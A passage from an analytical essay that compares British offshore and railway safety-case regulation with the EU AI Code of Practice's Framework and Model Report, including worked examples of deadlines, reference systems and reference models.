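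Regulation 26 is quicker because the regulator does not have to ask for revisions first. If the regulator considers the measures proposed in a safety case for preventing or limiting a major accident insufficient under the law, and notifies the duty holder, the installation must not operate until the regulator changes its mind. The explanatory note to the Regulations mentions a right of appeal to the Secretary of State against some of the regulator's decisions.

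#### The duty to follow the case

Under Regulation 28, the duty holder must ensure that people follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case that may affect health, safety or the environment. A duty holder that fails to do this can face criminal prosecution. It has a defence if following the procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. It also has a defence if somebody else broke their legal duty to cooperate and the duty holder had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence.

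If a company has promised in its safety case that two supervisors will check every permit, it cannot quietly reduce this to one because the platform is short of staff. Regulation 29 covers dangers that arise from the work itself. If an activity makes a major accident considerably more likely, the duty holder must act to reduce the risk, suspending the activity if necessary, and tell the regulator within 24 hours of acting.

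### The EU's "report on major hazards"

The "Offshore Safety Directive" in the title of the 2015 Regulations is *Directive 2013/30/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013). The EU adopted it after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and Thompson and Taylor credit it with introducing the safety case throughout offshore Europe. The 2015 Regulations and two other sets of rules put the Directive into effect in British waters. HSE says its way of regulating the industry has not changed since the UK left the EU.

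The Directive calls its main document a "report on major hazards". The operator prepares one for a production installation (Article 12) and the owner prepares one for a non-production installation (Article 13), consulting workers' representatives at the relevant stages. For a non-production installation, the owner must demonstrate that it has identified all the major hazards of the operations the installation can perform and reduced the risk of a major accident to an acceptable level. The report also describes the independent verification scheme. The regulator accepts a report by stating in writing that, if the company carries it out as written, it meets the Directive's requirements.

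The Directive also covers the company's own arrangements. Its first annex has separate parts for the report on major hazards, the corporate major accident prevention policy, and the safety and environmental management system. For a production installation, the annex lists information about the management system that is relevant to the installation as part of the report. Regulation 16 is stricter because it requires the British duty holder to demonstrate that its management system is adequate. This wording comes from Cullen, and the 1992 regulations contained a similar requirement two decades before the Directive.

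British law thus implements the EU's "report on major hazards" as a safety case. A document called a report in EU law can serve as a safety case, so the name "Model Report" does not show whether the Code's document does too.

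## Rail: certified management systems, and safety cases for equipment and changes

In the offshore industry, each installation has a safety case that includes a description of the company's management system. British railways adopted safety cases soon after the offshore industry did, but a railway safety case covered a company's activities rather than a particular site. Since 2006, train and infrastructure companies on the main line have instead needed a certificate or authorisation based largely on their management system. Engineers still write safety cases at a lower level, for signalling equipment and for the places where a railway installs it.

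### The railway safety cases of 1994 and 2000

The UK Government's *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* required anyone who ran trains, ran stations, or controlled the track and signalling to write a safety case and have it accepted before operating. HSE accepted the case of the infrastructure controller, the company that controlled the track. The infrastructure controller then accepted the cases of the train operators that used its track, and of some station operators, but only had to be satisfied about procedures that affected its own safety duties. A train operator therefore usually sent its case to another company for acceptance, and HSE received a copy.

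The UK Government's *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 2000* replaced these rules at the end of 2000 and gave HSE the decision on every case. The infrastructure controller still had to commission an independent assessment of each case and send HSE a recommendation, but HSE could reject the recommendation if it gave reasons. On a shared network, the controller also had to arrange for an independent body to audit its own operations and those of the train and station operators at least once a year. Operators had to let the public inspect their accepted safety cases, except confidential and security-sensitive material.

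A rail safety case had the same legal effect as an offshore one but a different subject. The 1994 and 2000 Regulations both define the case by the "operation" a company undertakes, and both let a company write one case for several operations. The 1994 Regulations allowed this only if the same body would have accepted all of them, a condition the 2000 Regulations dropped. A company with forty stations could cover them all in one safety case, whereas an offshore operator needs the regulator's written approval to cover two production platforms together.

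The required contents also differ. An offshore operator has to describe the seabed, the weather and the escape routes at one location, whereas a railway company had to give only a general description of its infrastructure, premises or plant. The railway company also had to report its risk assessments and, in the words Cullen had used after Piper Alpha, demonstrate that its management system was adequate. Of the sixteen items that the 2000 Regulations list, ten concern how the company is run, such as staff competence, contractors, accident investigation and emergencies. The railway safety case was already close to a description of a management system, so replacing it with a management system was a smaller step than it would have been offshore.

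### Why Britain replaced the railway safety case

*The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006*, usually called ROGS, made that replacement. A main-line train operator must have a safety management system and a current safety certificate. An infrastructure manager, the new name for a company that runs track or stations, must have a safety management system and a safety authorisation. The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which took over railway safety from HSE in 2006, issues the certificates and authorisations.

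A safety certificate has two parts. In Part A, ORR accepts the company's evidence that its management system meets the requirements. In Part B, ORR accepts the evidence of how the company will meet the rules for operating safely on the particular network. The certificate states the type and extent of the operation. An authorisation names the infrastructure and covers its safe design, maintenance and operation. ORR's decision is mainly about the organisation, but tied to a particular railway business. A company certified to run a few freight trains at night can't use the same certificate to start a large passenger service.

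| | 2000 Regulations | ROGS |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator accepts | The safety case | Evidence about the management system and how the company meets the safety rules |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date, but a thorough review at least every three years unless HSE set another interval | Up to five years |
| Changes that need prior approval | Any revision that makes the case materially different | Substantial changes to the type or extent of a train operation, or to infrastructure, its energy supply or the principles for operating and maintaining them |
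| Changes that need only notice | No such category | Major changes to how the company meets the management system requirements, new types of work, new types of vehicle |
| Withdrawal | No power to revoke | ORR must revoke if the holder no longer meets the conditions and this creates a significant risk |

Tramways, and other systems on which no vehicle may exceed 40 kilometres per hour, need a management system but no certificate.

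#### The stated reasons

The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives European law as the main reason. A 2004 directive on railway safety required every member state to use management systems and certificates, so that differences between national rules would stop keeping train companies out of other countries' markets. Under it, Part A of a certificate issued in one country was valid in the others, and a company operating in another country needed only a new Part B.

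The government also wanted its inspectors to spend less time assessing safety cases on paper and more time out on the railway, checking whether companies were controlling their risks. It expected the new requirements to be less bureaucratic and quicker for companies, which paid for the assessments.

Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's track, objected to losing a rule that made train operators comply with its safety case. The Department for Transport replied that the directive treats all companies on the network as equal partners who must cooperate, so none could impose its safety case on the others.

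These reasons do not include a failure of safety cases, and the memorandum describes the old and new regimes as broadly comparable in intention and effect. It also predicts safety benefits from the change in inspectors' work, without estimating their size. It puts the cost of main-line accidents at £1.32 billion over ten years, but states that the share the change would save could not be calculated.

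The Department for Transport's *Post Implementation Review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety)* (2016) later found that ROGS was working well, based partly on a 2015 survey in which 71% of 56 respondents agreed. The survey shows that many of the people who had to follow the rules found them acceptable, but it provides little evidence about whether companies manage risk better than they did with safety cases.

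#### The EU's single safety certificate

The EU has since replaced the 2004 directive with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/798* (2016). Article 9, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Directive (EU) 2016/798 Article 9*, requires train operators and infrastructure managers to set up management systems that help the EU's railways meet common safety targets. Each must document its system, including who is responsible for what.

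A train operator now needs a single safety certificate, which replaces the earlier two-part certificate. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2016/798*, the certificate is evidence that the company has set up its management system and can operate safely where it intends to run trains. The EU's railway agency issues it for operations in more than one member state. For operations in one country, the company can apply to the national safety authority instead. Infrastructure managers still need a national authorisation.

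Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. ORR says most ROGS requirements remain in place, with some provisions removed or reworded.

### How a railway assesses a change

A certificate covers how a company manages risk, so new signalling needs its own assessment. ROGS therefore requires a main-line company's management system to apply the EU's common safety methods, as they have effect in Britain. One of these, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), sets out how to assess the risks of a change.

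The duty falls on the "proposer", usually the company making the change, but it can be a manufacturer. The change may be technical, such as new signalling, or operational, such as a new procedure for dispatching trains. Organisational changes also count if they could affect operations or maintenance. A company that closes a maintenance depot and sends the work to a contractor must therefore consider the Regulation even though no equipment has changed.

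#### Whether the change is significant

If a change has no effect on safety, the proposer does not have to apply the full process. If it does have an effect, and no national rule settles whether it is significant, the proposer decides by expert judgement, using six criteria from Article 4:

- the credible worst outcome if the changed system fails, allowing for safety barriers outside it
- how new the change is, both to the railway industry and to the company making it
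- how complex the change is
- whether the company would be unable to monitor the changed system throughout its life and intervene
- whether it would be unable to go back to the old system
- whether the change is significant when added to other recent changes to the same system that nobody judged significant at the time.

The last criterion makes it harder to avoid assessment by splitting a large project into small steps. But Article 4 gives no scores or weights, so two competent engineers could judge the same change differently. If the proposer decides the change is not significant, it only has to keep documents that justify the decision.

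As with a material change offshore, the company makes the first judgement on whether a change is significant, even though finding that it is would delay its own project. The rail company at least has a list of criteria to apply. It must also summarise these decisions in its annual safety report, and the national safety authority supervises how it applies the Regulation.

#### Three ways to accept a risk

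For a significant change, the proposer sets out the system's purpose, boundary, surroundings and connections to other systems, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. It then identifies all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enters each one in a hazard record, with the measures against it and the organisation responsible. If a hazard carries so little risk that adding another protection would be unreasonable, the proposer can leave it without further analysis, but must justify doing so.

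For the other hazards, the European Commission allows three ways of showing that the risk is acceptable, and the proposer may combine them.

**Codes of practice.** In this Regulation, a code of practice is a written set of rules that controls particular hazards when applied correctly. It is unrelated to the AI Code. The code must be relevant to the hazard, and it must be either widely recognised in the railway industry or justified by the proposer to the independent assessor. For example, an established standard for earthing electrical equipment might cover the danger of electric shock. If it does, the risk counts as acceptable and the proposer need not analyse it further.

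**Comparison with a reference system.** The proposer can point to a similar system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval in the country concerned. The two systems must have similar functions and interfaces and work under similar operational and environmental conditions. Where the new system differs, the proposer must show that it is at least as safe as the reference system. If the proposer cannot show this, it must add protections for the differences.

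**Explicit risk estimation.** Where neither of those methods covers a hazard, the proposer estimates the risk in words, numbers or both, and compares the estimate with acceptance criteria that are derived from or based on EU legislation or national rules. A small change in the assumptions must not produce very different safety requirements.

A 2015 amendment added numerical targets for failures of technical systems. If the failure of a function could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the target is at most 10^-9 failures per operating hour. If it could lead directly to an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is 10^-7. The targets apply to the design of electrical, electronic and programmable systems, but not purely mechanical ones.

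One failure in 10^9 hours means one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation for a single device. But across a network with 10,000 such devices running at once, it means one failure about every 11 years on average.

Meeting the target failure rate is not enough to make the risk acceptable. A calculated failure rate covers random failures, such as a component wearing out, but not software mistakes, which are present in every copy from the first day. Van Gulijk, Bearfield and Thomas explain in *Security/Safety Assessment with the STAIRCASE Model* that nobody can accurately predict how often such mistakes will cause failures, so engineering standards prescribe design and testing methods instead. The Regulation likewise requires the proposer to control systematic faults through safety and quality processes suited to the target. The proposer must also record the conditions under which the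 equipment is safe to use and pass them to whoever has to show that it will work safely as part of the railway.

#### The assessment body and the final decision

An independent assessment body checks how the proposer carried out the process and what the proposer concluded. The body may be an outside firm, a unit within the company or, in some cases, the national safety authority. It needs accreditation or official recognition, and must meet an international standard for inspection bodies and specific requirements on railway risk. It cannot tell the proposer which of the three methods to use.

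The assessment body writes a safety assessment report, but the proposer decides whether to accept the change and can reject the body's conclusions if it documents and justifies its disagreement. The proposer then signs a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and the associated risks to an acceptable level.

Some new vehicles and major parts of the railway, such as signalling, also need the national safety authority's permission to enter service. But the authority must accept the proposer's declaration if the assessment meets the conditions of the Regulation. It may not ask for additional checks or risk analyses unless it can demonstrate a substantial safety risk, whereas offshore the company has to satisfy the regulator.

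The Regulation does not use the term "safety case", but the documents it requires contain much of what a safety case needs: a declared conclusion, the safety requirements that support it, evidence that the system meets them, and the assumptions behind the assessment. The operating company's management system governs how it assesses a change. Once the changed system is in use, the results of the assessment become part of the management system, under which the company keeps the hazard record up to date.

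#### From approval by the regulator to verification

HSE approved individual items of new railway equipment under separate 1994 regulations until ROGS ended this in 2006. The Department for Transport argued that companies introducing new equipment were best placed to control the risks, and that the regulator should give direct approval only in the highest-risk areas. The Department's advisers did not think new equipment was one of these areas.

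For railways other than the main line, ROGS requires safety verification of new or altered vehicles and infrastructure that could significantly increase risk. As in the offshore regime, an independent and competent person carries out the checks under a written scheme and must finish them before the equipment enters service. The requirement also applied to main-line operators until the government removed it, according to the Department for Transport.

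Heritage railways, which run old trains largely for visitors, opposed the change because the regulator had usually approved their projects without charge, and smaller railways might now have to pay outside experts instead. Light rail operators doubted that they could rely on verification by the companies building their lines, because those companies would be under commercial pressure to hand over the system before resolving every safety problem. The government answered that its inspectors would still enforce the rules. But enforcement helps only if an inspector finds the problem, whereas under the old arrangement the regulator had to look at the equipment before anyone could use it.

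### Safety cases for signalling equipment

ROGS places its duties mainly on companies that run or maintain railways, so it does not cover equipment suppliers. But an operator cannot show that its railway is safe without knowing how the equipment behaves when it fails. The *Rail Code of Practice for Security-Informed Safety*, from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), explains that railways therefore expect suppliers to provide a safety case for their product or service.

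For electronic signalling, the form of that safety case comes from EN 50129, a European standard. The case has six parts:

1. The definition of the system identifies exactly what the case covers, including the versions of the hardware, software and documents.
2. The quality management report gives evidence that the developers controlled the quality of their work throughout the project.
3. The safety management report shows how they identified hazards, set safety requirements, and organised independent checks.
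4. The technical safety report explains why the design is safe. It covers normal operation, the effects of faults, outside influences such as heat or electrical interference, and the results of tests. It also lists the safety-related application conditions, the rules that anyone using the equipment must follow for the argument to hold.
5. A section on related safety cases identifies any others that this one relies on and shows that the system meets their conditions.
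6. The conclusion brings the evidence together and argues that the system is adequately safe, provided that users follow the conditions.

The second and third parts are about management, so even a safety case for equipment contains evidence about an organisation. That evidence covers the project that produced the equipment, not how a railway company that buys the equipment will look after it.

The 2018 edition also requires the safety case to cover IT security. NPSA notes that developers must describe how they have evaluated threats that could affect safety functions and how they have protected the system against them.

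#### The three levels

EN 50129 lets developers divide the safety argument into three levels so that they do not have to repeat all of it for each installation.

| Safety case | What it covers | Example | Where engineers can reuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic product | A product, independently of any particular use | A computer designed for signalling | In any application that meets its conditions |
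| Generic application | A type of use | The computer with software for controlling stations under one country's signalling rules | At any site of that type that meets its conditions |
| Specific application | One installation | The same system set up for the tracks and signals of a named station | Only at that installation |

A specific application safety case has two parts. In one, the engineers argue that they have designed the system correctly for the site. In the other, they show that the installed equipment matches the design and that there are suitable arrangements for testing, operating and maintaining the equipment.

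The application conditions link the levels. If a manufacturer states in its product case that the computer is safe only below a certain temperature, the engineers at each station have to show that the equipment room stays below it. Otherwise, they could cite a sound product case to support an unsafe installation.

### One product at two stations

Suppose a manufacturer develops a computer to serve as an interlocking, the equipment that prevents signals and points from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. The computer has three processors that compare their results. If one processor's result differs from the other two, the computer shuts out that processor, and if the remaining two results then differ, the computer turns all the signals red.

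In the generic product safety case, the manufacturer calculates that a dangerous failure will occur less than once in 10^9 hours. The calculation assumes that somebody replaces a faulty processor within 24 hours, because the longer the computer runs on the remaining two, the more likely both are to go wrong in the same way. The safety case therefore makes replacement within 24 hours an application condition.

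The manufacturer then adds software for one country's signalling rules. In the generic application safety case, it argues that the software will never allow conflicting routes at a station with up to 40 sets of points and no level crossing. An independent body assesses both cases.

An infrastructure manager wants to install the system at a small inland station, where it will replace mechanical levers. The manager decides the change is significant because a failure could cause a collision, the company has never used a computer interlocking, and it could not easily put the levers back.

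In the specific application safety case, the company's engineers check that the data in the computer match the real track layout, that each cable leads to the right signal or set of points, and that the system blocks every pair of conflicting routes. They also show that technicians with spare processors can reach the station within an hour. They do not repeat the argument that the three processors are safe. The assessment body reports on this work, and the company signs its declaration.

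Two years later, the company chooses the same system for a station on an island. Under Article 15 of Regulation 402/2013, a new assessment body may not call the earlier assessment into question. This applies only if the company shows that it will use the system under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the assessors applied equivalent criteria for accepting risk. Much of the earlier work meets that test, but two things differ on the island.

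Technicians have to come by ferry, which can take three days in winter, so the company cannot simply cite the manufacturer's original failure rate. It can either train local staff and keep spare processors at the station, or ask the manufacturer to recalculate the rate for a longer repair time.

The island station also has a level crossing, which the generic application case excludes. The company needs a separate argument for the crossing, perhaps based on a recognised code of practice or on a similar crossing elsewhere. The inland station has no crossing, so it cannot serve as the reference system for this argument. It might serve as one for ordinary train routes if two years of operation count as "proven in use", but the Regulation does not specify how long is enough.

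The manufacturer's calculation assumes that a processor is replaced within 24 hours. Once both stations are running, that assumption is also an entry in the infrastructure manager's hazard record and a job for its maintenance staff. If the infrastructure manager later abolishes the night shift to save money, that is an organisational change affecting maintenance, so it has to apply the six criteria again.

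#### When engineers reuse the wrong evidence

This went wrong on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales, which used a signalling system that sends speed limits to a display in the driver's cab. In 2017, a driver reported a fault with the display. According to van Gulijk and colleagues, the system had restarted the previous evening and then stopped sending temporary speed restrictions to several trains. The restrictions were meant to give people at seven level crossings enough warning of an approaching train. The signallers could not tell that anything was wrong, because their screen still showed the restrictions in force.

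The supplier had adapted some of the software from a product used in Spain. Much of the safety case documentation that assessors examined for this part of the system came from a different project. Investigators found so little of the original design work that the supplier had to reverse-engineer its own equipment.

The generic levels are meant for reusing safety arguments, so drawing on existing documents was not a fault in itself. But the engineers also had to establish that the old argument fitted the new system, and nobody found the weakness during design, approval or testing. Van Gulijk and colleagues propose that bidders supply an outline safety case before a railway awards the contract. They think this method would very likely have prevented the failure, though they are judging their own method with hindsight. Earlier scrutiny would at least have given the railway a chance to ask for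 the missing design records.

They also point to a difficulty that better records would not remove. Engineers usually develop railway systems on the assumption that they can identify the hazards at the start and that these will not change, but the software on a modern train may need an update every month. The company has to consider each update as a change under Regulation 402/2013. Most will look too small to be significant, so a later update, such as the twelfth, may reach an independent assessor only through the criterion that adds up recent changes.

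## The view that the Code divides the work in the same way

If the Code divides the work as the offshore and rail industries do, the Framework corresponds to the management system and the Model Report to the safety case. Authors who use older industries to interpret the Code each cover only part of this comparison, so most of the support for the comparison comes from the wording of the legal texts.

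### What the texts have in common

Under Commitment 1, a Framework is meant to outline the provider's processes and measures for managing systemic risk. The glossary by Samwald and colleagues defines such management as "coordinated processes and measures to direct an organisation with regard to systemic risk". Regulation 8 of the 2015 Regulations requires an offshore duty holder to write a document setting out its management system, including its structure, responsibilities, procedures and resources. In both cases, the document describes the system, which is what the company actually does.

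Measure 1.1 requires a Framework to give a high-level description of the processes for "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". How much of the system the Framework has to describe depends on how one reads that phrase. METR takes it to mean Commitments 2 to 6, under which the provider identifies and analyses risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and protects the model. METR's example framework also covers matters under Commitments 7 to 10, such as culture and incident reporting, but METR does not derive most of them from Measure 1.1.

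The glossary supports a wider reading. It includes "governance mitigations" among risk mitigations, and places Commitments 1 and 7 to 10 in that category. On this reading, every Framework must also describe how the provider funds its safety staff, encourages them to raise concerns and handles serious incidents. This reading seems better, because Measure 1.1 refers to processes for adhering to the whole chapter. It also makes the Framework look much more like an offshore management system, which must cover the organisation as well as its technical controls.

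The Model Report resembles the specific half of the offshore design in some details. Schedule 6 to the 2015 Regulations requires an operator to list the operations its platform can perform and those it will carry out. A provider similarly has to describe the model's capabilities and its expected use. The operator states the limits for safe operation, and the provider states the conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

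### Authors who look to other industries

The strongest outside support for this view is the European Commission's report on Commitment 8, published on 28 October 2026. It addresses how to interpret the commitment and what providers should prioritise. Its legal analysis considers the wording of the measures, the surrounding text and related law, and the measures' purpose. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile*, the second of which holds that a rule should be read so that it has practical effect.

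The report draws on this analysis and on best practice in other safety-critical industries to make recommendations, including a detailed checklist for allocating responsibilities. A provider deciding how to organise its risk management therefore has good reason to study how older industries do it. All of this is more relevant to the Framework than to the Model Report.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a risk management process that providers must carry out when they make major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. Offshore operators need a new or revised safety case at similar points, and railways have to assess a change at similar points too.

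AI Frontiers criticises the Code by comparing it with other industries. It argues that future regulation should move towards explicit thresholds for acceptable risk, like those set by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Code's lack of such thresholds sets it apart from aviation, but less so from British offshore law, which requires companies to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable and leaves them to show what that means on their own platforms. Railways have numerical targets for some technical failures and rely on other methods elsewhere. The lack of a number therefore does not by itself distinguish the Code from every older industry, and the larger difference is that a provider also writes the criteria it has to meet.

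### The functions compared

The table rates how closely each part of the Code matches a provision in offshore or rail law. A close match means the two do much the same job, whether or not a regulator has to approve the result. The ratings come from comparing the texts, not from a named author.

| Function | The Code | Offshore or rail provision | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and responsibilities | Measures 1.1, 8.1 and 8.2 | Offshore regulations 7 and 8, Schedules 1 and 3 | Close |
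| Hazard identification | Measures 2.1, 2.2 and 7.3 | Offshore regulation 16(1)(c), Schedule 3 | Close |
| Management of change | Measures 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 7.6 | Offshore regulation 24, Schedule 3; rail Regulation 402/2013, Article 4 | Partial: the Code concentrates on changes to models |
| Audit | Measures 1.3 and 8.1 | Offshore regulations 16(1)(b), 16(3) and 27 | Partial: the yearly assessment need not be independent |
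| Culture | Measure 8.3 | Offshore Schedules 1 and 2 | Close |
| Workers' part in preparing the specific document | None | Offshore Schedule 6, paragraph 4 | Missing |
| Evidence about one model or site | Measures 7.1, 7.3 and 7.4 | Offshore regulation 16(1)(d), Schedule 6; rail specific application safety case under EN 50129 | Close |
| Reasons for accepting the risk | Measures 4.1 and 7.2 | Offshore regulation 16(1)(d); rail Regulation 402/2013, the three ways to accept a risk | Partial: the provider sets its own criteria |
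| Relying on an earlier assessment | Appendix 2 | Rail Regulation 402/2013, reference systems | Partial: the Code accepts some models that never had a full assessment |
| Update triggers | Measures 1.3 and 7.6 | Offshore regulations 23 and 24 | Close |
| Showing for each model or site that the company's system is adequate | None | Offshore regulation 16(1)(a) | Missing |

#### Identifying hazards

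Both regimes separate the company's general procedure for identifying hazards from its results for a particular model or platform. To help providers with the procedure, the Code lists 37 possible sources of risk, including a model's ability to detect testing, its tendency to seek power, and its number of users. Engineers use hazard checklists in much the same way, to reduce the chance of overlooking something.

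The offshore duty is stricter about the result, because the operator has to demonstrate that it has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident, whereas the provider describes its process and the risks it found. The rating is still close because a provider must always consider the four risks specified in the Code and search for others.

#### Managing change

A Framework's trigger points work like an offshore company's procedure for managing change. In METR's example, the developer runs lighter tests each time effective computing power doubles, after each stage of further training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. Staff therefore don't have to decide each time whether a change needs any testing.

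The Code covers changes to the organisation less fully. The rail rules explicitly cover organisational changes that could affect operations or maintenance. If a provider halves the team that watches for misuse, the model stays the same but one of its protections is weaker. Measure 1.3 requires the provider to reassess its Framework if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the cuts will materially undermine the Framework, but no measure specifically requires it to check a reorganisation in advance.

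#### Auditing the system

Offshore audits have to be objective. The duty holder keeps each audit report for three years, both on the installation and at an address in Great Britain, together with a record of what it did in response.

A provider's yearly assessment of its Framework covers much of what an auditor would look at, but Measure 1.3 does not require the assessor to be independent. A provider can make up for this through the assurance function in Measure 8.1, for instance by having its internal auditors do the assessment. The provider must send the AI Office the Framework and any updates, but no measure requires it to send the assessment. If the assessment leads to no update, the AI Office may see the provider's reasoning only by asking for it.

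#### Culture and the workforce

The two sets of rules are similar enough on culture that a company could use much of the same programme for both. Each encourages staff to report problems and protects whistleblowers. Offshore law also requires the duty holder to work effectively with elected safety representatives, and each safety case summarises how the workforce took part in preparing it.

A provider has no duty to consult its staff when it writes a Model Report. Offshore workers live beside the hazard, so they have a personal stake in the safety case that most AI developers' staff lack. But like offshore workers, staff who tested a model may know of weaknesses that managers missed, so consulting them would be useful.

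### Two models and two platforms

Suppose a provider releases a large model on 1 March 2027 and a small one on 1 June. On 15 November, it gives the large model access to new software tools. Suppose also that an offshore operator opens a large platform and a small one on the same two dates. On 15 November, it wants to start using new gas-processing equipment on the large platform, which would materially change the safety case.

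| Event | What the provider does | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027: large model or platform | Confirms the Framework by 15 February. Sends the Model Report by 1 March, or by 22 March if it qualifies for a delay | Sends the safety case by 1 September 2026 and obtains acceptance before opening |
| 1 June 2027: small model or platform | Sends a Model Report for the small model by 1 June, with the same possible delay. The Framework can stay as it is | Sends a safety case by 1 December 2026 and obtains acceptance before opening |
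| 1 September 2027: six months after the first release | Sends an updated Model Report for the large model, unless an exception applies | Nothing due |
| 15 November 2027: new tools or equipment | Completes a new assessment and updates the large model's report before releasing the tools | Sends the revised safety case by 15 August and obtains acceptance before the revision takes effect |
| 1 March 2028: a year after the first release | Assesses the Framework, if nothing has required this sooner | Follows its own audit programme |

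The offshore dates assume that the regulator does not shorten any notice period. If it accepts the large platform's case on 1 February 2027, the first thorough review is due by 1 February 2032.

#### The large model's release

The Framework deadline of 15 February is two weeks before release. It would be earlier if the provider notified the Commission of the model before 18 January, because the Framework is also due within four weeks of that notification. If the provider confirms the Framework on 15 February, the AI Office must receive it by 22 February. The Model Report date of 22 March is 15 business days after release.

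#### The small model

The small model needs its own Model Report if it comes from a separate training run and is itself a model with systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines quoted by METR, everything a provider later develops from the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. If the small model were a cut-down version developed from the large model's run, the provider would treat it as another version of the large model and describe it in the existing report.

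To call the separate model "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the provider has to satisfy three conditions in Appendix 2:

- it cannot reasonably foresee a materially different way for the small model to cause that harm
- the small model scores no higher than the large one on relevant lightweight tests, apart from negligible or immaterial differences
- it knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

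The provider must also allow for uncertainty in the comparison. In the small model's report, it must explain why the large model is a suitable reference and why the small one meets the conditions. It can refer to evidence it has already sent to the AI Office instead of repeating it.

If the small model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider must still assess the model's risks and send a Model Report, but it can skip independent external evaluations, the six-monthly updates and the published summary of the report. The operator of the small platform gets no comparable concession, however similar the platform is to the large one. It needs a full safety case for the small platform, or the regulator's written approval for one case to cover both.

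The Code's reference model more closely resembles the reference system used for railways, which must have proved acceptably safe in use. Under the Code, a model can serve as the reference once the provider has completed a full assessment of it and the AI Office has received its report. If the provider takes until 22 March to deliver the large model's report, it cannot use that model as a reference before then.

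A model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 can also serve as a reference without a full assessment under the Code, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. This test is weaker than the rail test, because there may be no known problems only because nobody has looked for them thoroughly.

#### New tools for the large model

The provider has to finish its new assessment before users get the tools. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. The provider should therefore start testing by about 18 October if it wants to release the tools on 15 November.

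If the provider confirms the updated report on Friday 12 November, it has until 19 November to send the report to the AI Office. Users could therefore have the tools for four days before the AI Office sees the report, even without further delay. By then, the offshore regulator would have had the operator's revised safety case for three months.

The small model's report can usually stay as it is. The glossary specifies that comparisons between models refer to a single version, so the small model's reference is still the large model without the new tools. But the new tests might show that even this earlier version was much better at hacking than the provider had thought. If it no longer qualifies as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another one or to complete everything it skipped for the small model.

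The provider may also have to assess its Framework early, but if the criteria still work, it can leave the document unchanged.

### Why keep the company's rules separate

The most obvious benefit is less repetition. A provider with six models can decide once who investigates serious incidents, and change that decision in one document. Otherwise it would have to keep six descriptions consistent, and staff might follow an outdated one. Offshore companies get less of this benefit because each safety case describes the management system, so an operator with six platforms may have to revise six cases after a major reorganisation.

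Separating the two also makes it easier to work out how far a problem extends. If testers recorded the wrong scores for one model, the provider has to correct that model's evidence. But if the provider's criteria allow too much help with cyberattacks, it has to reassess every model it judged by them. Similarly, an offshore company that finds a corroded valve might only need to replace that valve, or it might be inspecting too rarely on all its platforms.

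The two kinds of document also need different people. Directors can decide how much authority a chief risk officer has but are unlikely to know whether a hacking test gave the model enough time. The people who run the test may know this but lack the power to delay a release. Schedule 1 to the 2015 Regulations accordingly makes directors and other officers responsible for the company's policy, while BP left much of the work on its first safety cases to the platforms' own teams.

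Setting criteria before testing a model also makes it harder for a company to adjust them to fit the results. The Code's deadlines only partly ensure this order. In the example, 20 business days of testing would have to begin by 1 February to finish before the large model's release, but the company could confirm its Framework as late as 15 February. A company writing its first Framework could therefore see early results before deciding what counts as acceptable. For later models, it already has criteria and must explain any change to them in the Framework's changelog.

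General rules can still fail in a particular case. An incident team that works well for a chatbot may be too slow for a model that carries out hundreds of tasks at once without supervision. An offshore operator must show in each safety case that its management system is adequate for that installation. No measure in the Code requires a provider to show in a Model Report that its Framework is adequate for the model concerned.

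## The view that a Model Report is not a safety case

A provider could meet Commitment 7 without producing a structured argument that its model is safe. It could list test results without connecting them to its conclusion, give the reasons for its acceptance criteria only in the Framework, and never show that the Framework suits the model. Practice in the offshore and rail industries supports the last objection much more than the first two.

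### A justification with no set structure

Providers must give a "detailed justification" under Measure 7.2 and the evidence under Measure 7.3, but no measure requires them to state which piece of evidence supports which part of the justification.

Take the earlier example of a provider whose model has reached the second tier for cyberattacks. A structured argument might begin with the claim that this risk is acceptable as long as the company sells the model only through its own monitored service. Four smaller claims could support it:

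- the model cannot carry out a serious attack without an expert's help
- the monitoring detects most attempts at misuse
- staff respond to alerts before a user can do much damage
- if the first three claims hold, the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the provider ran twelve tests, and the one that tried out the monitoring gave an unclear result. With the claims laid out, a reader can see that the second claim depends on that test alone, so the unclear result puts the whole conclusion in doubt. If the provider lists its results in one chapter and argues for the model's safety in another, the same result may look minor beside eleven good ones.

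Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a similar fault in an existing safety case template for AI. Its developers claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and put evidence directly underneath, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. That argument is needed because a model may fail a hacking test either because it can't hack or because its testers didn't try hard enough.

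But offshore law doesn't prescribe a structure of claims either. Regulation 16 lists what the duty holder must demonstrate, and Schedule 6 lists facts about the installation. An operator could satisfy both with a document in which the argument is hard to find, and Thompson and Taylor's complaints about 1,000-page cases suggest that some do. The rail signalling standard EN 50129 is stricter, because it requires the sixth part of a safety case to bring the evidence together in a conclusion. A badly organised Model Report would fall short of good engineering practice, but the lack of a prescribed structure does not distinguish Model Reports from offshore safety cases.

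### Acceptance criteria in another document

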